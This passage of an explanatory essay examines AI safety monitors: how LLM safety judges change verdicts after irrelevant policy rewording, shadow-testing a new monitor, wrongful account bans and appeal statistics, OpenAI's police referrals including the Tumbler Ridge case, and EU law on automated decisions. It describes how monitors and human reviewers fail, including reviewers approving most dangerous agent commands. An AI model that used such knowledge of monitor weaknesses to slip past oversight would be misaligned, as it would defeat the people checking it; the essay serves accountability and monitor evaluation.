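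Even a rewording that keeps the policy's meaning needs this check. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that 18% to 43% of the verdict changes after such edits were unjustified, because the case was clear and the new policy was equivalent. In one example, a judge that had returned "unsafe" in every run switched to "safe" after the researchers moved an exception irrelevant to the case to the front of the policy.

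Known cases cover only the problems someone has thought of, so the operator should next run the new monitor alongside the old one. Both judge the same live calls, but the gate acts only on the old monitor's verdicts. If the monitors disagree on 150 of 10,000 calls, people can review those 150 to see which was right more often.

Some of those disagreements will be noise. In Rane's tests, pairs of identical runs differed on 25 to 62 of the 3,380 questions. A check that used only one such pair as its baseline rejected a setup that hadn't changed. Rane recommends at least three runs of the old version to measure its normal variation, unless batch-invariant kernels have removed it.

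A silent run can't reveal harmful calls that both monitors allow, so the random reviews have to continue. It also can't show how agents will respond to the new monitor's denials, because the agents never receive those denials. For irreversible actions, the operator can let either monitor block a call during the first weeks after the switch, and keep the old version ready in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

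## What is owed to a person on whom the verdict falls?

A person who loses an account to a false alarm can only ask the company to reconsider, whereas an agent can retry its command. To make a good case, the person needs to know what the company thinks they did. Company policy and the law determine how much the person learns and whether a human reviews the decision.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process for handling signs of violence in ChatGPT in which a person makes the decision. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff then read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation, because the tools can detect a signal without capturing what the user meant. If the staff find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately and may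 close the user's other accounts. The user can appeal.

OpenAI promises less for violations in general. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), staff "may" review flagged content and the company "may" notify the user of its reasons. That wording allows a monitor to close an account with no person involved.

Anthropic's monitors are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, and several can run on one conversation at once. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company takes action against whole accounts, but it does not commit the company to a human check before a ban. Banned users can appeal through a form, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that those banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data.

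### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Staff first escalate these cases for deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.

OpenAI applied a stricter version of this test in June 2025. Its automated system flagged an account and staff reviewed it. The company banned the user but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Eight months later the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, cites press reports that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and that some had wanted to call the police.

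In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had loosened its criteria several months earlier, so the main change probably predates 2026. Staff can now find an imminent risk even if the user never mentions a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. The ban had achieved little because the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

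OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't disclose how many referrals led to charges, so outsiders can't tell how often it was wrong. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

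A referral can lead to someone being detained before any trial, as happened in one case that OpenAI cited. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators may have misread some of the messages because they couldn't see what he was responding to. A company that refers a user should send the whole exchange.

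Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, reports that Anthropic made two voluntary referrals to police in six weeks, with no published threshold for either.

Reports of child sexual abuse material go separately to NCMEC, the US clearing house, and are much more numerous. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Most came from matching uploads against known files, which is strong evidence, but 2,018 came from a classifier that flagged new material and could have been wrong.

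*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, argues for a legal duty to report serious online threats. It also acknowledges that sending police to someone who has broken no law is dangerous, since a startled person may react in a way that escalates the visit, so it calls for experts to screen cases first. The EU already has a reporting duty. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. Suspicion is a lower bar than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". It is unsettled whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

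### How many bans do appeals overturn?

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the most recent figures, shown here with those from its earlier reports. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
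| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The counts also include bans for reasons that can be detected without a language model, such as signing up from an unsupported country.

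The 10.6% is a share of appealed bans, not of all harmless accounts, so it is not a false-alarm rate. If every reversal was correct and concerned a ban from the same half-year, at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. It would be higher still if reviewers also upheld some wrongful bans. Calculating a false-alarm rate from any of these numbers would also require the number of harmless accounts that the monitor judged.

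The people who appeal aren't a random sample of those banned. An innocent owner has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with fifty disposable accounts, which pushes the reversal rate up. But some innocent people give up or never find the appeal form, which lowers it. The rate also depends on how a company handles appeals, since one that rejected every appeal would have a reversal rate of zero however many innocent people it had banned.

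Companies also correct mistakes outside the appeals process. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI restored a group of wrongly suspended users within three hours, according to a copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). A user in the Baltics described what may be the same incident on OpenAI's forum, in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*. The user appealed at once and received an automatic denial. According to the user, whose claims are unverified, OpenAI then restored everyone who had not appealed, but support had no way to override a denied appeal.

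OpenAI's main figures page, *Trust & transparency*, has no counts of bans, appeals or reversals. Its EU reports are hard to use for estimating a false-alarm rate because they count warnings as suspensions, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The EU's public DSA database collects platforms' reasons for individual restrictions, including whether they used automation. It doesn't record whether an appeal later succeeded, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate from it either.

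### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Erasing an account that a family business depends on would probably be significant enough, but closing one that somebody used twice might not be. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

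A score can count as a decision even if another company acts on it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, decided in December 2023), a German credit agency calculated how likely a person was to repay, and a lender refused that person a loan. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had ruled the other way, the agency could have argued that it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

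A firm that sells violation scores to platforms could be in SCHUFA's position if the platforms close accounts largely because of those scores. The judgment doesn't directly settle whether a decision is still "solely" automated when a platform's own staff confirm its own monitor's flags. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so having an employee click "confirm" on every flag would not be enough.

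In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

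The Court's "actually applied" standard is hard for a language model monitor to meet, because the reason the monitor writes may not be what caused its verdict. An explanation based on rerunning the case with one fact changed comes closer. For example, the platform could tell a suspended user that the monitor no longer flags the conversation when a particular message is removed.

Article 22 had not been amended by mid-November 2026. The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states agreed their position on the wider GDPR reform in October, but talks can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to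 White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned on 17 November (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

### Reasons, appeals and oversight

The DSA applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. When a hosting service removes content or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, Article 17 requires it to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Under Article 20, online platforms other than small ones must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. If Article 20 applied to the account, an automatic denial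 like the one the forum user described would violate it.

Whether the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies depends on the service. OpenAI includes ChatGPT itself in its DSA report, while Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be covered.

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties, but only on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and that helps them avoid trusting its output too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The high-risk list omits ordinary content moderation but includes monitoring workers' behaviour and deciding whether to end their contracts. A delivery company whose monitor suspends couriers could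 therefore be covered.

These duties don't apply yet. The Council of the EU adopted an amendment to the AI Act on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

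| Law | Account ban | Police referral | Blocked agent command |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | If solely automated and significant | If solely automated | Rarely |
| DSA Articles 17 and 20 | On services they cover | No | No |
| AI Act Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Only in high-risk uses, once the duties apply | Usually not | Usually not |

A police referral has the most serious consequences in the table, but the DSA gives the user no right to be told the reasons or to complain, because a referral doesn't restrict the service. The AI Act's law enforcement category covers systems used by or for the police, so it normally doesn't cover a company's own decision to report someone.

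A blocked command rarely counts as a decision about a person. None of these provisions would have required PocketOS to give its agent reasons or an appeal. But if the blocked command would have paid a customer's insurance claim, the block could significantly affect that customer, and Article 22 might apply. If an employer used the monitor's log to evaluate the developer who ran the agent, the system could fall within the AI Act's employment category.

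### Should a person decide before a final sanction?

The case for requiring a human decision is strongest when the sanction is permanent, because an appeal afterwards comes too late. A reviewer can ask the user for an explanation and notice that a threatening passage comes from a novel. A named person also has to answer for the decision.

Reviewing bans would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in half a year come to about 63,000 a day. At the rate assumed earlier, 200 cases per reviewer per day, checking them all would take about 315 reviewers working every day. Reviewing only the appeals would take 11. But at that rate, a reviewer working an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each case.

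Weak review is a more serious objection than cost. In Anthropic's permission study, people stopped only about 14% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught wrongful bans at the same rate, and 100 of 1,000 flagged users were innocent, they would still ban 86 innocent people after reading all 1,000 cases. The rate may differ for this task, but a reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first and usually finds it correct has the same temptation to agree. Routine approval can leave the user worse off than no review would, because the company can then argue that the decision was not solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply.

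Suspending first and erasing later avoids much of this, provided that the user receives the rule and the quoted passage and has time to reply. Before the platform erases anything, someone who had no part in the suspension should read the evidence and any reply without seeing the monitor's score. The platform should do this even if the user never appeals. Only about 3.5% of Anthropic's banned users appealed in early 2026, and not appealing is poor evidence that a user broke the rule. Because the account is already suspended, the review can wait until someone has time to do it properly.

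The expense of careful review is a poor reason to hurry a decision about a police referral. OpenAI made 200 referrals in a quarter, or about two a day, although its staff must read many more cases to find them. Tumbler Ridge shows that careful people can disagree about such a case and get it wrong. OpenAI should therefore record what the police found after each referral and check a sample of the cases it chose not to refer.
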